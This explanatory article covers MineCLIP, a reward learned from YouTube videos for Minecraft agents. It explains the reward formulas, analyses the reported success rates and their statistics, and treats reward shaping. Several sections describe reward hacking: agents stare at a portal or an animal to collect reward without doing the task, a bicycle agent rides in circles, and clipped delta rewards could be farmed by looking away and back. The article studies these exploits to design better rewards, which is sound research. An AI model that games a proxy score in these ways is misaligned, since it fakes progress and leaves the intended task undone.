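# Vision-language learned rewards in Minecraft and how agents exploit them

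## Minecraft tasks, rewards and video-text similarity

Minecraft is a video game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks, where players dig, build, farm, fight and explore as they please, with no fixed story. This freedom makes it an attractive test bed for artificial agents, but the game has no overall score, and reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent by trial and error, needs one. A reward function supplies the score by giving the agent a number at each step, and training changes the agent to make the total as high as it can. Programmers can write a reward function by hand for one task, or for ten, but writing them for thousands takes a great deal of work, and for some tasks nobody knows how to write one.

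Since 2022, several research groups have tried to learn the reward rule from YouTube videos instead. They train a model on narrated gameplay until it can score how well a few seconds of play match a sentence, then use that score as the agent's reward. The best known of these models is MineCLIP, released with MineDojo, a Minecraft simulator with a large collection of tasks. Agents trained this way sometimes milk the cow, but researchers have also seen them get high scores by staring at the target, keeping it in view from a distance, or looking at the sky.

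### What the agent sees and does

In the *MINEDOJO* experiments (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the agent receives the first-person screen image, a compass reading, its position, and the types of the blocks in a 3 × 3 × 3 cube around it. At each step it picks one of 89 actions. Of these, 81 control the camera (nine horizontal turns combined with nine vertical ones, in steps of 15 degrees, including one combination that leaves the view unchanged). Six more move the agent's body, and the last two are "use" and "attack". No single action milks a cow, so the agent has to find one, walk up to it, point the view at it and "use" an empty bucket.

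Checking whether it has done so is easy, because the simulator holds the true state of the world and a few lines of code can look for the milk. Fan and colleagues call such tasks programmatic. MineDojo has 1,581 of them, each with a success function that returns one or zero depending on the state of the world.

MineDojo also has 1,560 creative tasks, such as "Build a house", which come with a description and starting conditions but no coded success test. Two players could disagree about whether a dirt hut without a door or a furnished cave counts as a house, and no data in the game's memory would settle it. Whether a task is creative depends on what the simulator can report and has little to do with difficulty. "Find an ocean" is a creative task, for instance, because the simulator doesn't store the locations of oceans in a randomly generated world, and searching every chunk would take too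 much computation.

### Returns, and why rare rewards teach so little

An agent's policy is the function that takes in what it observes and gives out an action or, more often, a probability for each action. One attempt at the task, from a fresh start until the task ends or time runs out, is an episode. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, the goal is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. Most researchers let later rewards count for less. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, use the standard form, in which the return of an episode of T steps is

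R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that Fan and colleagues set to 0.99. At that value, a reward 100 steps later keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, and one 500 steps later keeps less than 1 per cent.

Small rewards add up under this formula. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 0.5 at every step gives a return of about 50 over a long episode, the same as a single immediate reward of 50. An agent can therefore do quite well by collecting middling rewards throughout the episode.

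Fan and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between letting the current policy play and adjusting it so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. Very large updates can ruin a policy, so a clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion (a fifth in the Minecraft experiments) in one round.

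PPO can learn only if the agent receives some reward, and a sparse reward, given only when the agent completes the task, may never arrive. Suppose a cow stands right in front of an untrained agent and dies after three attacks in a row. If the agent picks uniformly at random among its 89 actions, the chance that any given three steps are all attacks is (1/89)³, or about one in 705,000. An episode of 500 steps has 498 places where such a run could begin, so roughly one episode in 1,400 would contain one. The real odds are lower, because a real cow runs away, 80 of the 89 actions turn the camera, and the agent has to find the animal first. In every episode without a kill, the return is zero whatever the agent did, so PPO cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones.

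With only a sparse reward, Fan and colleagues' agents did about as badly as the arithmetic suggests. They milked the cow and sheared the sheep in 0.0 per cent of test episodes each, and hunted cows and sheep successfully in 0.3 per cent each. The same method did much better on "combat spider", presumably because a hostile spider comes to the player and the agent started with a diamond sword. Its success rate there averaged 47.8 per cent, with large differences between training runs.

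The usual remedy is a dense reward, which pays at many steps to guide the agent before it succeeds. For milking a cow, Fan and colleagues wrote this one by hand:

reward = 10 × (reduction in the closest distance to the cow so far) + 200 if the agent has collected milk

Agents trained on this reward succeeded in 62.8 per cent of episodes, again with large differences between runs. An agent earns the reward only when it gets closer to the cow than its closest distance so far. If every step towards the cow earned something, the agent could collect rewards repeatedly by walking back and forth. The distance comes from a simulated range sensor that the agent cannot read. Even a one-line reward for a simple task therefore took some care and some privileged information, and creative tasks often have no such quantity to measure.

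### From captions to similarity scores

The learned alternative goes back to CLIP, a model for still images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of related images and texts close together.

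"Close" here refers to direction. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each has length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation is the same for MineCLIP's embeddings, which have 512 numbers each.

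Radford and colleagues first trained their model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. They switched to the easier problem of predicting which whole caption belongs to which image. In this contrastive training, a batch of N images and their N captions gives N × N possible pairings, of which N are correct. Each update raises the cosine similarity of the matching pairs and lowers that of the mismatched pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion mismatched pairings.

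The same method works for video once an encoder has condensed a series of frames into one embedding. For a single clip, the training objective that Jiang and colleagues write out contains the fraction

exp(similarity to the true caption / λ) ÷ sum of exp(similarity to each caption in the batch / λ)

where λ, the temperature, controls how sharply the fraction responds to small differences. Training pushes the fraction towards 1. It gets there whenever the true caption scores well above the others in the batch, and any visible feature that separates them will do. If most of the other captions are about castles and lava, then a cow in the frame may be enough to pick out the sentence about milking one. The fraction is then already close to 1, and there is little pressure left to distinguish a cow that someone is milking from a cow that is just standing there.

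After training, the same fraction, called a softmax, turns a clip's similarities to any set of sentences into probabilities. The example below compares a clip that has a cow in the middle of the screen with the task prompt, "milk a cow", and two negative prompts, which describe other tasks. The similarities are invented. The multiplier of 100 (equivalent to a temperature of 0.01) is the highest that Radford and colleagues allowed when training CLIP.

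| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Multiplied by 100 | Weight relative to the top prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk a cow | 0.26 | 26 | 1 | 0.72 |
| hunt a cow | 0.25 | 25 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| shear a sheep | 0.22 | 22 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Each weight is e raised to the power of its score minus the top score (e⁻¹ is 0.37 and e⁻⁴ is 0.02), and each probability is a weight divided by the sum of the three weights. A difference of only 0.01 in similarity (second column) makes "milk a cow" almost three times as probable as "hunt a cow".

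The 0.72 measures how well "milk a cow" fits the clip relative to the other listed prompts, not the chance that the agent is milking a cow. If the researcher replaces "hunt a cow" with "hunt a pig", which scores 0.22, the probability of "milk a cow" rises to 0.96, although the clip hasn't changed. If all three similarities drop by 0.10 because the clip fits none of the prompts well, the probabilities stay the same, since the softmax uses only the differences between scores. The softmax therefore doesn't measure whether any prompt describes the clip well, and it can't assign any probability to "stand and look at a cow" if that prompt isn't on the list.

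### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A score like this is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the task its designers want done. The hand-written reward based on distance to the cow is another. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task, such as scoring well while leaving the cow unmilked. An agent that wanders about and scores badly has failed at the task but hasn't hacked its reward.

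Researchers have defined reward hacking in different ways, and the differences matter for Minecraft. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, this can hold only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. No useful proxy can therefore be unhackable across all policies, so the practical question is which bad policies training actually finds.

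*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This definition works well when the base policy is a human player, who can milk a cow, but less well when it is an untrained agent. An agent that has learned to stare at cows gets no milk, but neither does the untrained agent, so the staring would not count as hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires only a situation and an action where the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward. This describes a loophole, whether or not an agent ever uses it. For the Minecraft cases, the plain-language definition is the most useful of these because it covers the staring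 agent without requiring a baseline.

Correlation under a base policy does, however, explain why anyone would expect a video-text score to work. In human play, looking at a cow, talking about milking it and milking it tend to occur together. A model trained to match captions to clips can rely on any of these. Researchers then use the model to measure whether an agent is doing the task, and they train the agent to maximize the score. The agent doesn't have to keep these things together, so a score that picks the right caption for a human player's video may not still track the task once an agent is optimizing it.

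## MineDojo and MineCLIP: a reward learned from YouTube videos

The MineDojo release by Fan and colleagues includes a simulator, a set of tasks, and a large collection of Minecraft material from the internet. MineCLIP learns a reward for the simulator's tasks from videos and what players say in them. How well that reward guides an agent depends on details at every stage, including which seconds of video are paired with which words and which of its own episodes the agent copies.

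### Over 3,000 tasks and 33 years of video

The 1,581 programmatic tasks come from templates in four categories: survival, harvesting materials and food, climbing the "tech tree" from simple tools to advanced ones, and combat. Fan and colleagues created more tasks from the harvest templates by varying the starting inventory, terrain, weather and light, then removed impossible combinations, such as growing certain plants in a desert. Collecting wool is fairly easy for an agent that starts with shears and a sheep nearby, but much harder for one that must first make the shears and find the sheep. The same check determines success in both cases.

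Of the 1,560 creative tasks, Fan and colleagues wrote 216 themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the other 302 by giving GPT-3 examples. One further task, defeating the Ender dragon (the game's final boss), is separate because it can take a human player many days. Few of these tasks have a hand-written dense reward, and MineCLIP was an attempt to provide a reward for the rest.

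To collect the training videos, Fan and colleagues searched YouTube for channels with phrases such as "Minecraft Guide", listed the videos on those channels, and kept the ones that the uploader had filed under Minecraft and that had an English transcript. They dropped videos with fewer than 100 views, videos shorter than a minute, videos taller than they are wide and anything age-restricted, and ran a toxicity filter over titles and descriptions. More than 730,000 videos remained, about 33 years of footage with 2.2 billion words of transcript. (The collection also has 6,735 pages of the Minecraft wiki and over 340,000 Reddit posts, which the experiments didn't use.)

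These videos record the screen and the player's voice, but not the keys the player pressed. An agent therefore can't copy the players' actions directly and has to find its own by trial and error.

### From a keyword to a training pair

To get training pairs from this footage, Fan and colleagues listed keywords for the creatures, blocks and items in the game and searched the transcripts for them. Around each match they took a stretch of transcript 16 to 77 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word, and CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77). They then picked a random moment when the player was saying those words and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around it. This produced 640,000 pairs of clip and transcript. The clips total at most 118 days of video, about 1 per cent of the footage.

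Suppose a player says, "I'll milk the cow later, but first I want to finish this roof." The word "cow" matches a keyword, so the procedure pairs the sentence with a clip of a roof. It never compares the picture with the words, so it relies on such mismatches averaging out over many clips. The keywords also name things rather than actions, so a match ensures that the transcript mentions a cow or a bucket, but not that anyone on screen is milking.

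The exact pairs used to train MineCLIP are not public. MineDojo's code page offers trained weights for both versions of MineCLIP and a superset of the clips that other researchers can sample from. Jiang and colleagues give the size of the open dataset as 13.8 million clips.

### How a clip becomes 512 numbers

MineCLIP has about 150 million parameters, and most of them come straight from CLIP. A clip passes through three stages.

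1. The frame encoder takes one picture of 160 × 256 pixels and returns an embedding of 512 numbers. It does this separately for each of 16 frames.
2. The temporal aggregator condenses those 16 embeddings into one.
3. A small adapter of two layers adjusts the result. At the start of training it changes almost nothing.

The text encoder turns a sentence into another 512 numbers. Both encoders start from CLIP's published weights, and Fan and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of each. The earlier layers keep the weights CLIP learned from ordinary internet pictures and captions.

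The aggregator comes in two versions. The simpler one averages the 16 embeddings, so frame order has no effect, and a clip of someone walking up to a cow gets the same embedding as that clip played backwards. The other version passes the embeddings through two transformer layers, whose attention lets each frame's contribution depend on the other frames and on its position in the sequence. It is slower, but it can in principle distinguish approaching from retreating.

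Training uses the same contrastive method as CLIP, but with much smaller batches of 64 pairs on each of eight GPUs. Each update therefore compares a clip with at most 511 wrong transcripts, while CLIP's training compares each image with 32,767 wrong captions. Training makes two passes through the data, which takes about 2,500 updates.

MineCLIP's 16 input frames can cover much less time during play than in training. In training, they are spread evenly over a clip of 8 to 16 seconds, so they are half a second to a second apart. During play, they are the agent's latest 16 consecutive frames, which can span less than a second because Minecraft updates 20 times a second. An action that takes a player several seconds may therefore fit in a training clip but not in the agent's window.

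### From 16 frames to a reward

Take an agent whose prompt is "shear a sheep". At each step MineCLIP computes the embedding of the last 16 frames and compares it with the embedding of the prompt and of several negative prompts, for which Fan and colleagues give "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow" as examples. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. The DIRECT reward is then

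r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where P is the probability of the true prompt and N is the number of prompts, including the true one. With four prompts, guessing at random would give each a probability of 0.25, so the agent earns only what exceeds that. The probabilities below are invented.

| The last 16 frames show | P | DIRECT reward |
|---|---|---|
| empty grass | 0.25 | 0 |
| a cow close up | 0.04 | 0 |
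| a sheep in the distance | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| a sheep close up, shears in hand | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Subtracting 1/N removes the reward for scenes that fit all the prompts equally badly. Without the subtraction, the agent in the first row would collect 0.25 at every step for looking at grass, or about 25 over a long episode. Because the reward can't go below zero, the agent gets no reward for looking at a wrong animal, but no penalty either.

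Without negative prompts, P would be 1 whatever the frames showed, and the reward would be 1 − 1 = 0 at every step. Adding "milk a cow" as a negative prompt lets the agent earn reward for having a sheep in view. Adding "hunt a sheep" should also make the reward depend on what the agent does to the sheep, but MineCLIP may be able to separate shearing from hunting more easily by the tool in the agent's hand. The shearing agent starts with shears and the hunting agent with a sword, so the tool is on screen before the agent has done anything.

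The MineDojo (2022) project site explains that the higher the correlation between video and text, the more the agent is on the right track. With the invented numbers above, this holds while the agent looks for the sheep and walks up to it, but the reward gives it no incentive to then shear the sheep. An agent that stands next to the sheep collects 0.55 per step, or about 55 in total if the episode runs long enough. If shearing ends the episode, the agent loses the rest of that reward, so any bonus for success has to be larger than the amount lost.

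*FOUNDER* (2025) still uses the formula unchanged in a Minecraft baseline trained with offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded play.

The reward has to be computed quickly because the agent needs one at every step. Fan and colleagues therefore compute the prompt embeddings once per task and keep the embeddings of earlier frames in memory, so only the newest frame has to go through the frame encoder. The agent's policy also uses this encoder to process the screen, and the encoder stays frozen while the agent learns. But the policy receives only the current frame, the agent's last action, and the position and block readings, while the reward depends on 16 frames.

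### Copying the best episodes

PPO trains the policy on these rewards, with a small extra term against jittery movement. Since each step is expensive, Fan and colleagues also made the agent learn from recordings of its own best episodes, a method called self-imitation learning, and found that it improved results considerably. Every task has its own buffer of recordings. An episode goes in if it succeeded, or if its return is at least

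mean return in the buffer + Δ × standard deviation of the returns in the buffer

with Δ set to 2 for the animal and combat tasks and 0.5 for the creative ones. After every 100,000 steps in the game, training switches from PPO to imitation. It draws the same number of episodes from each buffer and raises the probability of the actions that the agent took in them. All successful episodes have an equal chance of selection, while unsuccessful ones have a lower chance that grows with their return.

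Unlike PPO, self-imitation copies the whole episode, including useless actions, so it depends on selecting good episodes. On programmatic tasks, this selection can rely largely on the simulator's success test. Creative tasks have no such test, and MineCLIP is their only source of reward. If the agent spends an episode staring at its target and MineCLIP gives that a high score, the episode goes into the buffer and the agent learns to repeat the behavior.

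The lower threshold for creative tasks makes this easier. If new returns followed a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the buffer, about 31 per cent would exceed a threshold half a standard deviation above the mean, compared with about 2 per cent for a threshold two standard deviations above it. In programmatic tasks, a failed episode with a very high return can also enter the buffer, but the agent copies it less often than a real success.

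### Eight tasks and five rewards

Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on eight programmatic tasks in two groups of four, training one agent per group. In the animal group, cows, sheep and pigs appear near the agent, and acting on the wrong one counts as failure. In the combat group, the agent has a diamond sword, a shield and a full set of diamond armour. Two of its opponents are in the game's other two worlds, the zombie pigman in the Nether and the enderman in the End.

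For comparison, other agents trained on hand-written dense rewards. These all fit one formula:

reward = a × (1 for a valid attack) + b × (reduction in the closest distance so far) + 200 × (1 for success)

For milking, a is 0 and b is 10, which gives the reward described earlier. Shearing works similarly. For hunting, a is 5 and b is 1, and the closest distance resets whenever the agent hits the animal. A cow runs away when hit, and without the reset the agent would earn nothing for chasing it until the agent got closer than its previous closest distance. For combat, a is 5 and b is 0, since the monsters mostly come to the agent.

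The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. The figure after ± is the spread between runs.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Hand-written reward | Success reward only | Unadapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
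| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
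| Combat enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

On all eight tasks, the MineCLIP agents in this table received the simulator's true success reward in addition to the MineCLIP reward. The simulator's success signal also helped determine which episodes they copied. Fan and colleagues accurately describe their agent as working without any hand-designed dense reward, but a reader could easily take this to mean that it used no hand-coded reward at all.

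The fair comparison is therefore with the fourth column of results, where agents had only the success reward. Adding MineCLIP raised the success rate for milking cows from 0.0 to 64.5 per cent and for hunting them from 0.3 to 83.5 per cent. This is strong evidence that MineCLIP can lead an agent to a reward it would otherwise almost never find. The table has no column for MineCLIP without the success reward, so we can't tell from it whether MineCLIP would be enough on its own.

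An average success rate can mislead when the spread is large. The 64.5 ± 37.1 per cent for milking is almost exactly what three runs at 12, 91 and 91 per cent would produce, if ± stands for the standard deviation. Fan and colleagues don't list the individual runs, but a spread this large suggests that the agent either learns the task or doesn't, in which case no run is close to the average. The hand-written reward has the same problem on all four animal tasks.

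Agents rewarded by unadapted CLIP scored zero on every task. Even on the spider, they did worse than agents with only the success reward, which won almost half their fights. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones. But CLIP's embeddings must capture something about the animals, because in another of their experiments, an agent that used CLIP's original image encoder and learned by imitation milked the cow in 90.0 per cent of episodes. More likely, the image embeddings don't align well with the words of the prompt. The reward depends on this alignment, and training on Minecraft videos changes it.

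### Is MineCLIP as good as a hand-written reward?

Fan and colleagues compared the attention version with the hand-written reward using a paired t-test, which checks whether the average per-task difference in success rate is further from zero than chance would explain. The test gave p = 0.40, and they concluded that the two are comparable.

The test doesn't support that conclusion. A p-value of 0.40 means that if the two rewards were equally good on average, a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up in 40 per cent of such comparisons. A test can easily give this result because it has too little data to detect a difference that exists. The table has enough information to check:

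| Task | MineCLIP (attention) minus hand-written, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Milk cow | +1.7 |
| Hunt cow | +35.2 |
| Shear sheep | −40.2 |
| Hunt sheep | −33.8 |
| Combat spider | −7.0 |
| Combat zombie | −2.5 |
| Combat pigman | −12.0 |
| Combat enderman | −0.3 |

Across the eight tasks, MineCLIP scores an average of 7.4 points lower than the hand-written reward, with a standard error of 8.2. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −27 to +12, so MineCLIP could be a little better on average or a great deal worse, and eight tasks are too few to tell which. To show that the two rewards are equivalent, Fan and colleagues would have had to choose beforehand the largest gap they would accept in either direction, such as 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. The interval is almost 40 points wide, which is too wide for any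 reasonable limit.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the eight differences are not independent. The same three MineCLIP agents produced all four animal results, so a bad run affects several rows at once. The t-test also uses only the averages and ignores the large spreads around them.

MineCLIP and the hand-written reward often produce very different results on single tasks. On hunting cows, MineCLIP's score of 83.5 is 73% higher than the hand-written reward's 48.3, which is the source of the "up to 73%" improvement in the paper's introduction. On both sheep tasks, MineCLIP is far behind. Fan and colleagues count three tasks on which MineCLIP outperforms the hand-written reward, but the attention version does so on only two, one of them by 1.7 points. The third appears to be the zombie task, where the averaging version outperformed the hand-written reward.

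The sheep results improved when Fan and colleagues trained a single agent on all twelve tasks, purely by imitating successful episodes recorded from the earlier agents. Shearing rose from 12.1 to 73.5 per cent and milking from 64.5 to 91.5, with spreads below one point, although hunting cows fell from 83.5 to 46.8. The earlier training had evidently produced enough good shearing episodes to learn from, even though the agents seldom sheared a sheep by the end of it. On programmatic tasks, though, identifying those episodes requires the simulator's success test.

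This twelve-task agent could also learn new tasks from a MineCLIP reward. It had not been trained to hunt pigs and succeeded in only 1.3 per cent of episodes, but brief further training raised that to 46.0 per cent. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward and the same amount of practice stayed at 0.0 per cent. The learned reward seems to work much better for an agent that already has most of the skill than for one that has to discover it.

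### What the order of the frames adds

The averaging version of MineCLIP hardly worked on the animal tasks. The success rate for milking fell from 64.5 per cent with attention to 6.5 per cent with averaging, and the rate for hunting cows fell from 83.5 per cent to 0. On the spider task, the difference between the two versions was smaller than the spread between runs. On the zombie task, averaging did better, with a success rate of 72.3 per cent compared with 47.3 per cent for attention.

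A plausible reason is that in the animal tasks the agent has to find the animal, walk up to it and then act on it. A reward that ignores the order of its 16 frames scores getting closer the same as backing away. The spider and the zombie come to the agent, so it mainly has to face them and swing, and most of that is visible in any single frame.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frame order. The attention version has two extra trained layers, which could help by giving more weight to informative frames regardless of order. One could separate the two effects by training the attention version on clips with shuffled frames and measuring how much of its advantage remains.

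### The same model in other hands

Two other groups have since trained agents with MineCLIP, and some of their results are higher than the original ones and some are lower. Jiang and colleagues used the official weights and, like Fan and colleagues, combined the DIRECT reward with the success reward. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used MineCLIP as a baseline for their own method. They left out self-imitation, and MineCLIP and similar baselines used only the screen and the text goal, with no signal from the simulator. The table shows success rates in per cent. The ± is the spread between runs for Fan and colleagues and the standard error for the other two groups.

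| Task | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 31 ± 9 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 20 ± 0 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 9 ± 8 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 28.5 ± 16.7 | not tested |
| Combat spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 82.7 ± 2.5 | 11 ± 9 |
| Combat zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 57.4 ± 3.7 | not tested |

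Jiang and colleagues got much better results for shearing and very reliable ones for milking. But success at hunting cows, the best result in the original table at 83.5 per cent, fell close to zero. The standard error was nearly as large as the average, which suggests that one of their four runs learned to hunt and the other three hardly did. They used longer prompts, such as "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword", and stopped after a million steps, and either choice could have contributed. Whatever the cause, the original 83.5 per cent can't be due to the reward model alone.

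In Chen and colleagues' experiments, MineCLIP did worse on all four tasks than the success reward alone, which reached 37 per cent for milking and 84 per cent for the spider task. They warn against comparing their figures directly with the original ones because they did not use self-imitation. The success reward did far better in their set-up than in the original, where it never succeeded at milking, so their version of the tasks was probably easier to solve by luck. Unadapted CLIP also beat MineCLIP on three of the four tasks, although they used plain cosine similarity as the reward, without negative prompts.

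Chen and colleagues also tested MineCLIP's scores without training an agent. For each task, they took 100 pairs of screenshots and measured how often MineCLIP scored the one closer to the goal higher. It did so in 56 per cent of pairs for milking, 55 for shearing, 45 for the spider and 39 for hunting cows, where chance would give 50. Still images are a harsh test for a model built for 16 frames of video. But a reward meant to guide an agent towards a cow has to rank nearer views above more distant ones, and that difference in distance should be visible in still images.

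## Agents that stare at a portal, and paying for a rising score

A Nether portal is an upright frame of dark blocks around a purple surface, and a player who steps into it moves to the Nether. One of MineDojo's creative tasks is to find a portal, walk up to it and go through, but MineCLIP's prompt is only "find a nether portal". In an appendix on turning MineCLIP's output into a reward, Fan and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded with the raw probability of the prompt may learn to stare at an object like this without moving closer or interacting with it.

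Fan and colleagues describe this observation in one sentence. They don't report how many training runs ended in staring, how far from the portal the agents stood, or how often agents trained this way went through it anyway. The sentence is about the raw probability, P, rather than the DIRECT reward, which subtracts chance level from P. They call DIRECT "suboptimal" for static objects but don't describe what the agents did. For an agent that stares, though, the two rewards are nearly the same.

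### What an agent earns by staring

The number of prompts determines how much DIRECT subtracts. *RL-GPT* (2024), which combines reinforcement learning with program code in Minecraft, compares the task prompt with 31 negative prompts, so chance level is 1/32, or about 0.03. Suppose that a distant view of the portal gives P = 0.6. The agent then earns 0.57 per step under DIRECT, and 100 steps of staring earn it about 57. With the raw probability it would earn 60, so the subtraction removes only 5 per cent of the income from staring. (With a discount factor of 0.99, the 57 is worth 36 at the start of the episode.)

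Staring from a distance may not be the agent's best policy. If P rose to 0.8 close to the portal, an agent that walked up and stared from there would soon earn more than one that stayed where it was. Staying back is best only if the score doesn't rise as the agent approaches, or if it falls when the agent does what the task requires. The second case is plausible for a portal, because an agent that walks into the frame can no longer see all of it.

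Training can also get stuck on staring when another behavior would earn more reward. An agent with the portal in view earns 0.57 at every step. Most of its actions turn the camera, so a random action usually moves the portal out of view and lowers its reward. The agent would have to pick "forward" several times in a row to discover that doing so raises the score. Fan and colleagues' sentence fits either explanation, but their proposed remedy helps much more with the second.

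They found that DIRECT works well for farm animals and monsters, which, unlike static objects, "run around constantly". This may be because the agent has to follow a cow that wanders off to keep earning reward, although agents can learn to watch moving animals too.

An agent can learn to stare even when the reward contains no learned model. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a robot had to reach a position from which it could see a target. At every step it received a reward for facing the target, computed from the exact angle between its heading and the target's direction. It learned to stand still, facing the right way, and collect that reward. The angle was always correct, so the problem came from rewarding it at every step. To prevent this, *Sight Over Site* penalized the robot for staying within a small area for more than three steps in a row.

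### Paying for the change in the score

Fan and colleagues instead changed what the agent is paid for. Their DELTA reward is the change in the probability since the previous step:

r_t = P_t − P_{t−1}

If the agent turns towards the portal and P rises from 0.2 to 0.6, it earns 0.4 once. If it then stares for 100 steps and P stays at 0.6, it earns nothing more. Adding up the rewards of an episode of T steps shows why this holds for any route the agent takes:

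(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_T − P_{T−1}) = P_T − P₀

Each score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The total depends only on the first and last scores and can't exceed 1 however long the episode lasts, whereas under DIRECT it can grow with every step.

The cancellation also means that the agent gains nothing by looking away and back. Suppose P falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the agent turns away from the portal and returns to 0.6 when it turns back. The agent loses 0.5 and then regains 0.5. With discounting, its total reward for the two turns is slightly negative, because the gain comes later than the loss.

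This protection depends on the negative rewards. A designer might clip them to zero, as DIRECT does with scores below chance, to avoid punishing an agent for exploring. The agent would then lose nothing by turning away and earn 0.5 each time it turned back. Since each score covers 16 frames, a full swing away and back might take 32 steps. In 100 steps the agent could make three swings and earn 1.5, almost four times as much as it did for finding the portal.

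This loophole is old. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm of an agent that learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal. The researchers rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, an agent that repeats them for long enough earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each backward move closes the loophole. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the general rule that, without discounting, the added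 rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero.

### What discounting leaves behind

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the scores no longer cancel exactly. The exact version comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who asked which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. Their answer uses a potential, which is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The designer may add

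γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

at every step, and every policy that was optimal before remains optimal. As Klassen sets out the proof, the addition lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ of that state. Since all the actions shift equally, the best one stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of addition is safe in general. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

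DELTA has almost this form, with P as the potential. (The state then has to include the last 16 frames, since P depends on all of them.) It differs only in the missing γ, and one can separate the difference:

P_t − P_{t−1} = (γP_t − P_{t−1}) + (1 − γ)P_t

The expression in brackets is potential-based shaping. What remains, (1 − γ)P_t, is the raw probability multiplied by 0.01. DELTA therefore keeps 1 per cent of the staring income. Over a whole episode, the discounted return is

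γᵀP_T − P₀ + (1 − γ) × (P₁ + γP₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹P_T)

If an agent's score jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at the first step and stays there for the other 99, the agent receives a reward of 0.4 at once and then nothing. In the formula, the shaping part, γᵀP_T − P₀, comes to 0.02, and the leftover reward for staring comes to 0.38. These add up to the same 0.4, so the single immediate reward is worth about as much as a long series of very small ones.

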